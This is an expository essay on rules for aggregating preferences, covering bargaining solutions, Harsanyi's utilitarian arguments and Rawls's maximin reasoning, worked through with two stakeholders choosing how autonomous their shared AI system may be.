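# Choosing the rule for aggregating preferences: the veil of ignorance, meta-bargaining and agreement on procedure

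## The rules in dispute and how the choice between them decides the result

An aggregation rule takes the preferences of several people and returns one collective choice or ranking. Elections, arbitration and public budgets all depend on some such rule, even if it is unwritten. Two branches of economics study these rules. Social choice theory covers how a society should rank outcomes given its members' preferences, and bargaining theory covers what parties should settle on when each of them can refuse. Researchers in both fields understand the rules well but have not agreed on which one to use. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) notes that even specialists in voting have reached no consensus on the best procedure. Since the rules give different results, people who disagree about outcomes are likely to disagree about rules too. Political philosophers have long studied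 how to settle disagreements about rules, and the question has more recently come up in the design of AI systems.

Suppose two stakeholders, A and B, must agree on one specification for what their shared AI system may do. A wants a permissive specification that lets the system act mostly on its own, while B wants a strict one that requires human approval for anything consequential. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists this kind of case among the open problems in its *Safeguarded AI* programme, and asks which bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, that aligning an AI system becomes a problem of social choice once its decisions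 affect more than one person. They think this problem is largely sidestepped by the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pools many people's comparisons of pairs of responses. Recording each person's preferences separately would give developers better data, but they would still need a rule for combining those preferences.

### Turning preferences into numbers

Most of the rules in dispute work on utilities, which are numbers that represent a party's preferences. The standard way of obtaining them, due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, is to read them off choices between gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, illustrates the idea with a Mr Smith who may expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. If Smith can rank all such prospects, and his rankings meet a few conditions of consistency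 and continuity, then some utility function u represents them, and the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(pX + (1 − p)Z) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Z)

Suppose A and B are considering three specifications, and each assigns a utility of 0 to no agreement. With A's utility listed first, the strict specification is worth (0, 6), the intermediate one (6, 3) and the permissive one (9, 1). A's 6 means that A is indifferent between getting the intermediate specification for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the permissive one and a one-third chance of no agreement. Similarly, B is indifferent between the intermediate specification and a one-half chance of the strict one, and between the permissive specification and a one-sixth chance of the strict one, where the alternative in both gambles is no agreement.

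A party's preferences over gambles don't fix the zero or the unit of its utility scale, because if u represents those preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash sets each party's zero at the absence of cooperation, but the units remain arbitrary. A's and B's choices don't show whether one of A's units is worth the same as one of B's.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the parties could reach together, including through lotteries. For example, a coin toss between the strict and the intermediate specification is worth (3, 4.5), halfway between them. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that this is why the standard model assumes a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set's outer edge, the frontier, here consists of two straight lines, from (0, 6) to (6,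 3) and from (6, 3) to (9, 1). Every point on the frontier is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither party can gain without the other losing. The disagreement point, (0, 0), gives what the parties get if they reach no agreement. Either party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas any other point needs the consent of both.

Almost everybody accepts Pareto optimality, which rules out wasteful agreements. But it does not determine which point to choose on the frontier, which includes both A's favourite specification and B's.

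### Four rules and four results

Let x and y be the utilities of A and B, and let (a, b) be the disagreement point. Let X and Y be the most that A and B, respectively, could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would. In the example, a and b are 0, X is 9 and Y is 6.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, x + y. On the first line of the frontier, A gains two units for every one that B loses, and on the second, A gains three for every two that B loses. The sum therefore rises along the whole frontier, from 6 to 9 to 10, and the rule selects the permissive specification, (9, 1).

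The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains over disagreement, (x − a)(y − b). On the first line y = 6 − x/2, so the product is 6x − x²/2, which rises to 18 at x = 6. On the second line y = 7 − 2x/3, and the product falls from 18 to 9. The rule therefore selects (6, 3), the intermediate specification.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms from Nash's to derive a rule that selects the frontier point at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so that (x − a)/(X − a) = (y − b)/(Y − b). If t is that fraction, the solution has the form (9t, 6t). Substituting this into the equation for the first line gives 6t = 6 − 9t/2, so t = 4/7 and the result is (36/7, 24/7), or about (5.14, 3.43).

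The maximin rule maximises min(x, y), the utility of whichever party is worse off. A's utility rises and B's falls from left to right along the frontier, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting x = 6 − x/2 gives x = 4, so the result is (4, 4). If no single specification gives exactly these utilities, a lottery that picks the strict one with probability one third and the intermediate one with probability two thirds gives them on average.

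| Rule | A | B | Sum | Product | Lower utility | Lower share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 17% |
| Nash | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.14 | 3.43 | 8.57 | 17.63 | 3.43 | 57% |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 44% |

Each rule ranks first only in the column that measures its own aim. Anyone who defends the utilitarian result by pointing to its sum assumes that the sum is what counts, and the same applies to the other three columns.

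Across the four rules in the table, A gets 9, 6, 5.14 and 4, while B gets 1, 3, 3.43 and 4, so they rank the rules in opposite orders. The same conflict arises between any two rules that pick different points on a downward-sloping frontier, because a move along it that helps one party hurts the other. If A and B care only about results, which means they have outcome-induced preferences over rules, their argument about the rule is the same as their argument about the specification.

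The choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules may make fairly little difference to the result, but choosing the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, can change it greatly. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) rescaled bargaining problems so that each party's largest gain is 1 and calculated how far apart two solutions can be. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky the greatest distance is about 0.37. It occurs when the frontier has a corner at (1/2, 1), which the Nash rule selects, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties 2/3. The utilitarian solution can be almost 0.71 from either when the parties can trade utility at very nearly one for one. A slight advantage in the rate of exchange then gives one party almost all the gains, which the other two rules would split about evenly.

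Three of the four rules belong to one family. The exception is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which depends on the largest gain each party could have had. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use the power mean, which for two parties is ((x^p + y^p)/2)^(1/p). With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, so maximising it is utilitarian. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as Nash's product does when disagreement is worth 0, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. In the example, lowering p moves the solution from (9, 1) through (6, 3) towards (4, 4). Choosing among these three rules is in effect choosing p, which sets how heavily a low utility weighs against a high one. Armstrong and Mattei show that the voting rule with the highest expected welfare also changes with p when people report only rankings. Under some assumptions about voters'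 utilities, the Borda count, which awards points by rank, is best for the average, while a veto rule, under which each voter marks down only a last choice, suits the minimum.

The rules also respond differently to changes in the disagreement point. If B could secure a utility of 2 by walking away, the Nash solution would move from (6, 3) to (4, 4) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about (3.9, 4.1), both of which are better for B. Maximin would stay at (4, 4), because it compares levels of utility without reference to the disagreement point. Its close relative in bargaining theory, the egalitarian rule, would move, because it equalises gains over that point. The utilitarian solution would stay at (9, 1), which is now worse for B than no agreement. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, says this is why theorists do not usually count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining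 solution. Kıbrıs mentions that the rule can be repaired by confining it to outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Here that would yield (7.5, 2), leaving B no better off than if it had refused.

### Which rules need a common scale

All of these calculations assume that A's and B's numbers are on the same scale, but only two of the four rules need that assumption.

Tripling all of B's utilities shows which rules depend on the choice of units. The new utilities describe the same preferences, since B would still accept and refuse the same gambles. The corners of the frontier are now (0, 18), (6, 9) and (9, 3). Their sums are 18, 15 and 12, so the utilitarian rule now selects B's favourite specification instead of A's. Under maximin, the parties' utilities now meet at (7, 7), which is (7, 7/3) in B's old units and much better for A than (4, 4). The Nash product triples everywhere,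 so it is still largest at the intermediate specification. B's largest gain triples along with B's other gains, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction is still 4/7. A used to like the utilitarian rule best and maximin least, but now likes maximin best and the utilitarian rule least, so the parties cannot tell which of these two rules favours them until they have fixed the units.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the utilitarian rule requires comparable units, so that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss, while maximin requires comparable levels, so that it makes sense to call someone the worst off. Adding 5 to each of B's original utilities raises every sum equally, so the utilitarian choice is still the option originally scored (9, 1). The maximin choice moves to the option originally scored (7.2, 2.2), because B now looks well off. The figures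 for A and B are on a common scale only by stipulation. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone could establish such a scale, for instance by imagining life as another person with that person's tastes.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid this dispute, but Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, gives a reason for caution about preferring them on that ground alone. Rules that assume no common scale can still compare people, because ratios of one person's gains stay the same whatever the unit and can be compared with another person's ratios. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does so openly when it matches A's four sevenths with B's. Baccelli's main example is relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Applied to A and B, with disagreement as each party's zero, it produces a tie. The intermediate specification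 scores 2/3 + 1/2 and the permissive one 1 + 1/6, so both total 7/6, as does every lottery between them. The rescaling removes the need to ask whose units are larger, but it relies on a judgement that everyone's best prospect should count the same, which benefits a party with little to gain from any agreement.

### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

A and B therefore need a rule for choosing the rule. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, described this difficulty for political constitutions. A group must select its decision rule under some rule, which must also have been chosen somehow. They called this a problem of "infinite regression". A and B cannot settle the question by applying one of the four rules, because each rule, applied to the results in the table, selects its own result. A vote would not settle it either, because two people with opposite rankings would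 tie.

Buchanan and Tullock's own solution was to require unanimity at the constitutional level, where people choose rules for a long run of decisions and may accept one that will sometimes go against them. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls removed the knowledge that sets A against B by putting the choice behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which of the people affected by the rule they will be. Harsanyi concluded that such people would maximise average utility, and Rawls that they would protect the worst-off position, so the veil itself needs examining along with the results. David Gauthier, also a philosopher, let the parties know who they are and looked for the bargain that rational people would still strike. In meta-bargaining, each party names a bargaining rule, and a fixed procedure determines the result from those rules. Parties might also cooperate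 while each keeps its own rule.

Other proposals change what the parties compare. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* derives the choice of a voting rule from people's preferences over the properties that such rules satisfy, in the hope that these preferences are easier to reconcile. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), voters judge a voting rule by how often they expect it to give them what they want, so one can ask whether a rule would survive a vote conducted under that same rule.

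## Harsanyi's case for average utility

A and B rank the four rules in opposite orders because each knows which party it is. Harsanyi proposed judging outcomes as someone would who had an equal chance of being either. He sketched this in a two-page paper, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he added a separate argument that does not involve a veil of ignorance. He was departing from the prevailing approach, as Mongin and Pivato recount in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2016). Social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow had recently founded, assumed that people know for certain what the alternatives are, whereas Harsanyi built his account of social welfare on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of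 choice under risk.

### A preference with an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from their moral ones. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) gives the example of a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him a wealthy capitalist, whereas under socialism he would be at best a minor official. This preference is natural, but nobody would call it a moral judgement about the two systems. It would be a moral judgement if he chose without knowing his position in either system and assumed he was equally likely to take the place of any member of society. He can still make such a judgement when he does know his position, as long as he makes a serious effort to disregard what he knows about himself and choose as if the chances were equal.

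Such a chooser needs extended preferences, which rank being one person, with that person's situation and tastes, against being another. For example, the chooser must compare being A under the strict specification with being B under the permissive one. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) state a condition that many presentations leave implicit: when the chooser imagines being A, they must rank prospects exactly as A does. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory that serves a lot of fish. Whether this diet is fair to the students depends on how much they like fish, and the judge's taste for it is irrelevant.

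If the chooser accepts and refuses the same gambles as A when imagining being A, then the chooser's utility for being A must be a rescaled version of A's own utility u, of the form k·u + c with k positive. The same holds for B, possibly with a different k and c. These constants express how the chooser compares A's life with B's. Harsanyi believed that people could in principle get such comparisons right because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, but this assumption is disputed. The running example assumes a common scale, so the chooser can use A's and B's figures unchanged.

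The chooser must also be rational under risk, which for Harsanyi meant satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms a person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect (this is the independence axiom). Finally, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. With n people and a 1/n chance of being each of them, the expected utility of a specification s is

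V(s) = (1/n)·u₁(s) + (1/n)·u₂(s) + … + (1/n)·uₙ(s)

which is the average utility of the n people.

For a fixed group, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum, so this chooser applies the utilitarian rule. The average and the sum can favour different options only when a decision affects how many people there will be. Gustav Alexandrie, commenting on *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a post by Ben_West (2020), notes that Harsanyi favoured the average in those cases.

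In the running example, the chooser has a half chance of being A and a half chance of being B. The permissive specification, which the utilitarian rule selects, has an expected utility of ½·9 + ½·1 = 5. The expected utility is 4.5 for the Nash result, 30/7 (about 4.29) for the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, 4 for the maximin result and 3 for the strict specification. The chooser would therefore pick the permissive specification, even though it leaves B with a utility of 1.

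Even a cautious chooser should prefer a coin toss between 9 and 1 to the certain 4 that maximin offers, because these figures are utilities, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern method has already allowed for caution in assigning them. A chooser who dislikes risk gives a lower utility to the prizes that only a risk-lover would chase. Once the scale is fixed, the coin toss is by construction as good as a certain 5, so turning it down for the 4 would mean counting the same caution twice. If the figures were sums of money, a cautious person might well take the 4.

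Rawls objected that utilities of this kind express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that gambles are only a means of measuring how much a person cares about something. Suppose someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, despite the poor odds. Harsanyi's explanation is that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to this person as $5 does, though the buyer might simply enjoy lotteries. Similarly, someone who would run large risks to get a university education shows how badly they want one, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with a concept of justice that takes this into account. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, call the equal-chance model "a great intellectual advance" but find that it yields classical utilitarianism only with a further assumption about how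 utility is measured.

### The aggregation theorem of 1955

Harsanyi's other main argument does without the veil. It concerns a group, or an official acting for one, that ranks prospects on behalf of people who know perfectly well who they are. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Then, as Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility u must have the form

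u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the group also prefers whatever at least one member prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

The proof is easier to follow with two people, and the version here adapts one by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Let W(x, y) be the group's utility when A gets x and B gets y, and set W(0, 0) = 0. In a joint lottery, a coin toss decides between the intermediate specification, (6, 3), and no agreement, (0, 0). In a split lottery, it decides between (6, 0), which benefits only A, and (0, 3), which benefits only B. A expects 3 from either lottery and B expects 1.5 from either. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too:

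½W(6, 3) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(6, 0) + ½W(0, 3)

Therefore W(6, 3) = W(6, 0) + W(0, 3), so the group's utility is the sum of one part that depends on A and one that depends on B.

The next step is to find the form of each part. A is indifferent between (6, 0) and a two-thirds chance of (9, 0) with nothing otherwise. B gets nothing either way, so B is indifferent too. The group must again be indifferent, so W(6, 0) is two thirds of W(9, 0). The same reasoning holds for other values, so A's part is proportional to x, B's part is proportional to y, and W(x, y) = ax + by.

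This proof uses outcomes such as (6, 0) that A and B may be unable to bring about. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992, that people's individual outcomes can be freely recombined. They consider it harmless because ethics can deal with merely possible cases. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they need harder algebra and do not always yield a unique set of weights.

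The two lotteries also show that a group using a different formula can overrule a preference that all its members share. Suppose the group values each outcome by the product of A's and B's utilities and maximises the expected value of that product. The joint lottery then scores 9 and the split lottery 0. If the prizes in the split lottery rise to (6.2, 0) and (0, 3.2), A expects 3.1 from it instead of 3, and B expects 1.6 instead of 1.5, so both prefer it to the joint lottery. The group would still choose the joint lottery, because the split lottery still scores 0. A group that valued outcomes by the lower of the two utilities would make the same choice, with scores of 1.5 for the joint lottery and 0 for the split one.

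Defenders of the Nash and maximin rules can avoid this by applying their formula to the parties' expected utilities, as the calculations for the running example do. The group then respects unanimity but violates the independence axiom. Under maximin, the strict specification scores 0 and the intermediate one scores 3, but a lottery with a one-third chance of the strict specification and a two-thirds chance of the intermediate one scores 4. The group would prefer the lottery to either of its possible results, which no maximiser of expected utility would do. For the same reason, no choice of weights makes (4, 4) the single best point. If b is exactly twice a, it ties with every other point on the line from (0, 6) to (6, 3), and with any other weights some other point scores higher.

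Both ways of avoiding Harsanyi's conclusion have defenders. Some people think a lottery can be fairer than any of its results because it gives each side a chance, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 paper as a source for rejecting independence. They also cite philosophers who would require the group to respect unanimity about certain outcomes but not about risky prospects. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't refute these views, but it does show that anyone who rejects a weighted sum must give up one of the theorem's conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

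*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when a decision maker violates the unanimity condition only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. This matters in practice because few committees or companies satisfy such conditions exactly.

The 1955 paper also contains an argument, developed three years earlier by the economist Marcus Fleming, that does not use probability. Its main premise is that when a choice between outcomes affects only two people, everyone else's situation should not influence which outcome is better. The argument needs at least three people, so it does not apply to A and B alone. Its conclusion is also weaker than the aggregation theorem's. Blackorby and colleagues show that it allows the group to transform each person's utility before adding. For example, if the group takes logarithms, the sum ranks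 outcomes in the same order as the product of utilities, which the Nash rule uses when disagreement is worth 0.

### Where the weights come from

The aggregation theorem does not fix the weights, and in the running example the weights determine which specification is selected. The weighted sum selects the permissive specification if B's weight is less than 1.5 times A's, the intermediate one if it is between 1.5 times and twice A's, and the strict one if it is more than twice A's. A and B could therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about which specification to choose, because they could disagree about the weights.

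Agreeing to use equal weights doesn't settle the matter, because tripling B's units has the same effect as tripling B's weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers already means something.

One remedy is to add an impartiality premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this principle puts everyone's well-being on the same scale with the same weight. But it assumes that we can tell when two people are equally well off. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational and impartial person must act as if making such comparisons, even without the facts to support them, much as a rational gambler must act as if assigning probabilities.

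The equal-chance model sets the weights another way, by using the chooser's probability of being each party as that party's weight. A chooser with probability p of being A values an outcome at px + (1 − p)y. If p is 0.35, B's utility counts nearly twice as much as A's, and the intermediate specification is best, at 4.05 against 3.9 for the strict one and 3.8 for the permissive one. The permissive specification is best only when p is above 0.4. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much each party counts, and setting it at one half counts them equally.

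This is why the figure of one half is not a guess about the facts. A has no real chance of turning out to be B, so no evidence could show that the true probability is 0.35. Harsanyi thought equal probabilities were reasonable for someone in complete ignorance, which Rawls and others have disputed. But he also interpreted them, without relying on any theory of ignorance, as expressing the moral principle that basic value judgements must give "the same a priori weight" to everyone's interests.

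Giving every person equal weight still requires deciding who counts. If A speaks for one person and B for nine who all share B's utilities, an equal chance of being any of the ten makes p equal to 0.1, and the strict specification wins with an average of 5.4. If A and B count as one party each, the permissive specification wins. Ben_West acknowledges that the aggregation theorem gives little guidance on whom to include, and the same is true of the equal-chance model.

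Harsanyi wrote in 1955 (quoted by Ben_West) that the use of average utility follows "without any additional ethical postulates". This is correct only because his definition of a moral judgement, as a choice made with an equal chance of being anyone, already contains an ethical assumption. Moehler (2018) treats the use of equal probabilities as a moral commitment to an ideal of impersonality, not a technical matter of decision theory. Someone with a different ideal could accept Harsanyi's mathematics and still refuse to choose between specifications by their average utility.

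## Rawls's case for protecting the worst-off position

Rawls also put the choice behind a veil of ignorance, but he did not let people assume an equal chance of being anyone, and he concluded that they would reject the principle of average utility. He made the argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), summarised part of it for economists in 1974, and revised it in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), correcting some of his earlier reasoning.

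Rawls proposed two principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, its economic system and the family. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement, the difference principle, ranks below the others, so a government may not take the vote away from some citizens to speed up economic growth, even if the poorest would gain most.

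Rawls left open whether the difference principle holds outside a society that has already secured these liberties and opportunities. He offered no rule for two stakeholders choosing a specification for an AI system, so calling the maximin result of (4, 4) "Rawlsian" is only shorthand.

### The original position

Rawls imagined a meeting, the original position, at which representatives of the citizens agree on principles of justice. Each representative tries to do as well as possible for one citizen, feels no envy, and takes no interest in how the other citizens fare. The representatives don't know their citizen's class, sex, race, talents, religion, aims in life or attitude to risk, or how rich their society is. They do know the general findings of economics and psychology. They also know that resources are moderately scarce and that people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion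 and morality.

The parties choose from a list of principles that includes several versions of utilitarianism. They compare the principles two at a time, and their choice must be unanimous. Since they all have the same information and the same aims, they have nothing to bargain over. Rawls acknowledged that this method can show only that his principles are better than the others on the list.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls answered that the thought experiment creates no new obligations but helps people work out what follows from convictions about fairness they already hold. He applied this consistently in *A Theory of Justice*, where a slaveholder tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness, and that behind the veil he would have chosen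 average utility even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thought the slaves could not answer the slaveholder by pointing out that he never really ran that risk. They would have to show that people in the original position would reject his principle.

The only thing Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know is which person they will be. Rawls's parties know much less, because he wanted principles that could be used to criticise existing preferences and institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice that segregation has encouraged. A chooser who gave equal weight to all existing desires would let that prejudice influence the law. Harsanyi later excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences from the calculation, but Rawls asked what in utilitarianism justified leaving them out.

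### Primary goods in place of utilities

Parties who don't know their citizens' aims cannot calculate utilities, so they compare shares of primary goods, which citizens need whatever their aims. Rawls listed basic rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers that come with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He used "social bases of self-respect" to mean features of institutions, such as equal citizenship, that help people see their own lives as worthwhile. Anyone can check what a person earns or is legally free to do, but A and B have no public way to check each other's utilities.

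An index of primary goods needs weights for the different goods, and Rawls mostly avoided choosing them by using income and wealth as a stand-in. He identified the least advantaged as the income class with the lowest lifetime prospects. This measure overlooks people who need more than others to reach the same quality of life, and he left severe disability to separate principles.

The running example therefore only approximates his view, because its figures measure how much A and B want each specification. B may have a utility of 1 under the permissive specification merely because B strongly dislikes autonomous systems, while losing no income, rights or opportunities. Rawls would not count B as badly off for that reason.

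### When to guard against the worst outcome

A person following the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrated the rule with three options whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on unknown circumstances. The last two columns here are not in his original table.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
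| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Maximin picks the third option. Someone who treated the three cases as equally likely would also pick it, so this example doesn't separate Rawls's reasoning from Harsanyi's. The two lead to different choices if, say, Case 3 has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The second option is then worth $1,110 on average and the third only $750, but maximin still picks the third.

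Rawls did not think maximin was a sensible rule in general. He described a choice between an option that pays either 0 or n and another that pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second, even when n is a million, and he agreed that this becomes irrational at some point. Following the economist William Fellner, he held that the rule is reasonable under three conditions:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
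- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

He argued that all three hold in the original position. He held that a probability estimate must rest on some known facts, and the parties know no particular facts about their society. They could still treat all positions as equally likely because they have no reason to do otherwise, but he thought they would not risk their descendants' liberties on such weak grounds. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, traces the disagreement to this choice between assuming equal probabilities and guarding against the worst.

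Rawls also considered an argument for real equal chances, adapted from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Over a long run of decisions, gains and losses might even out, so that maximising utility each time would be best for everybody. If A and B faced many decisions like the running example and swapped places at random, the utilitarian rule would give each of them about 5 on average. Rawls replied that this requires many small, independent decisions, and that the important ones are not like that. For example, abolishing tariffs on imported food may permanently shift wealth from landowners to industry. Similarly, if A always wants the permissive specification and B always wants the strict one, the utilitarian rule gives B 1 every time.

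By 2001 Rawls gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. His clearest case is religious freedom, where the parties don't know whether their citizens belong to a majority or a minority faith. If they adopt average utility, restricting a small minority's worship might sometimes raise the average. His own principles rule out such restrictions and, he argued, still give everyone a satisfactory life. A trustee who risked a citizen's freedom of worship for the chance of a higher income would not understand what religious conviction is. Utilitarians reply that such restrictions hardly ever maximise utility in practice. Rawls thought the parties would still rather secure their liberties directly than depend on uncertain calculations.

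The condition about gains above the minimum makes sense for money or primary goods, but not for the utilities in the running example, which already reflect how much each gain matters.

Suppose instead that the figures are amounts of primary goods, and that each unit above 4 is worth only a tenth as much to anyone as each of the first 4. Suppose also that a further specification gives each party exactly 4. The permissive specification is then worth 4.5 to A and 1 to B, an average of 2.75. The intermediate one averages 3.6, and the equal one averages 4. Even a chooser who has an equal chance of being either party, as Harsanyi assumes, would pick the equal specification. The same is true whenever units above 4 are worth less than half as much as units below.

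Rawls discussed a utility curve of this kind in 2001. He accepted that one could describe his parties as maximising such a function, but thought one could do the same for any theory of justice by constructing the function to fit. He based the curve's shape on his view of what free and equal citizens need, not on what people actually prefer.

### The difference principle is not the maximin rule

In 1971 Rawls described his two principles as the maximin solution to the problem of justice, and many readers concluded that the difference principle depended on extreme caution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the distributive criterion and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule.

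The maximin rule is for one chooser who faces several possible outcomes, only one of which will occur, whereas the difference principle compares distributions in which people occupy all the positions at once. A cautious investor can therefore follow maximin without having any view about inequality, and a government that knows exactly what its tax policy will do can apply the difference principle without facing uncertainty.

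In the *Restatement*, Rawls held that maximin reasoning strongly supports the equal basic liberties but gives little support to the difference principle. He called his failure to explain this in *A Theory of Justice* a serious fault. He agreed with Harsanyi that maximin is irrational as a general rule, but this objection doesn't undermine his final argument for the difference principle.

That argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth, since no party has grounds for claiming more than the others. The parties would allow inequalities that benefit everyone, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training or attracts people to demanding jobs. They would stop where any further gain to the better-off would leave the worse-off with less. Rawls illustrated this with a curve that rises from equality to a peak, which the difference principle selects, and then falls. Moving past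 the peak in favour of the better-off leads first to the Nash point and then to the utilitarian point. The outcomes in the running example follow the same order, from (4, 4) through (6, 3) to (9, 1).

Rawls called the falling part of the curve the conflict segment, because one group can gain there only if the other loses. He saw the difference principle as an agreement not to enter it. A and B cannot avoid that conflict, because their whole frontier slopes downwards. Maximin gives them equal utilities only because a lottery can produce (4, 4). If they had to choose one of the three specifications without a lottery, maximin would select the intermediate one, whose minimum utility of 3 is the highest of the three, and A would get twice as much utility as B.

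One objection is that the difference principle gives too much weight to tiny changes at the bottom. It could forbid a policy that would gain the better-off a billion dollars because the policy would cost the worst-off a penny. Rawls answered that such cases don't arise in a society with equal liberties and open careers, where the prospects of different groups tend to rise together. His answer is a claim about how economies work, so anyone who applies maximin to an arbitrary set of options cannot rely on it.

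### Keeping the agreement

Rawls thought the parties were limited in what they could accept because they are making an agreement, not just a choice. Anyone who makes an agreement in good faith must expect to keep it however things turn out, and can't plan to escape the consequences as a gambler might. The parties therefore have to consider what he called the strains of commitment. He argued that they cannot accept average utility if they doubt that citizens who lost out would willingly live by it for life.

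Some critics, including Gauthier, object that parties with identical information and aims are not making an agreement, because one of them could decide for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some contracts, such as marriage, are mutual pledges rather than bargains.

Rawls claimed that the less advantaged bear a greater strain under utilitarianism than the more advantaged bear under the difference principle, but whether this is true depends on how strain is measured. In the running example, B loses 3 if the parties choose (9, 1) over (4, 4), whereas A loses 5 if they choose (4, 4). If strain depended on the size of the loss, A would have the stronger complaint. Rawls's claim requires a measure based on where people end up and for whose benefit they accept less. Under the utilitarian rule, B must accept less so that someone already better off can have more, whereas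 A does not have to do this under maximin.

Rawls also required that citizens know which principles govern their society. This rules out the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that utilitarianism might work best if only an enlightened few knew about it. If utilitarianism is public, people who lose out know that society is sacrificing their interests to those of others, which Rawls expected to damage their self-respect. He added that estimates of total utility are so speculative that each side would suspect the other of slanting them. But this last point supports counting primary goods more than it supports maximin. A and B could argue just as bitterly about units under a maximin rule that used utilities, and utilitarians could choose to maximise average primary goods.

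Rawls also wanted principles that would be stable, in that people who grew up under them would come to support them from a sense of justice. He thought the difference principle had an advantage because it draws on reciprocity, the tendency to treat others as they treat us. Utilitarianism requires the worse-off to identify with the interests of people who have more, and he considered this kind of sympathy a much weaker motive. These are predictions about human psychology, and he was not certain of them. He allowed that even the inequalities the difference principle permits might be too large for a stable society.

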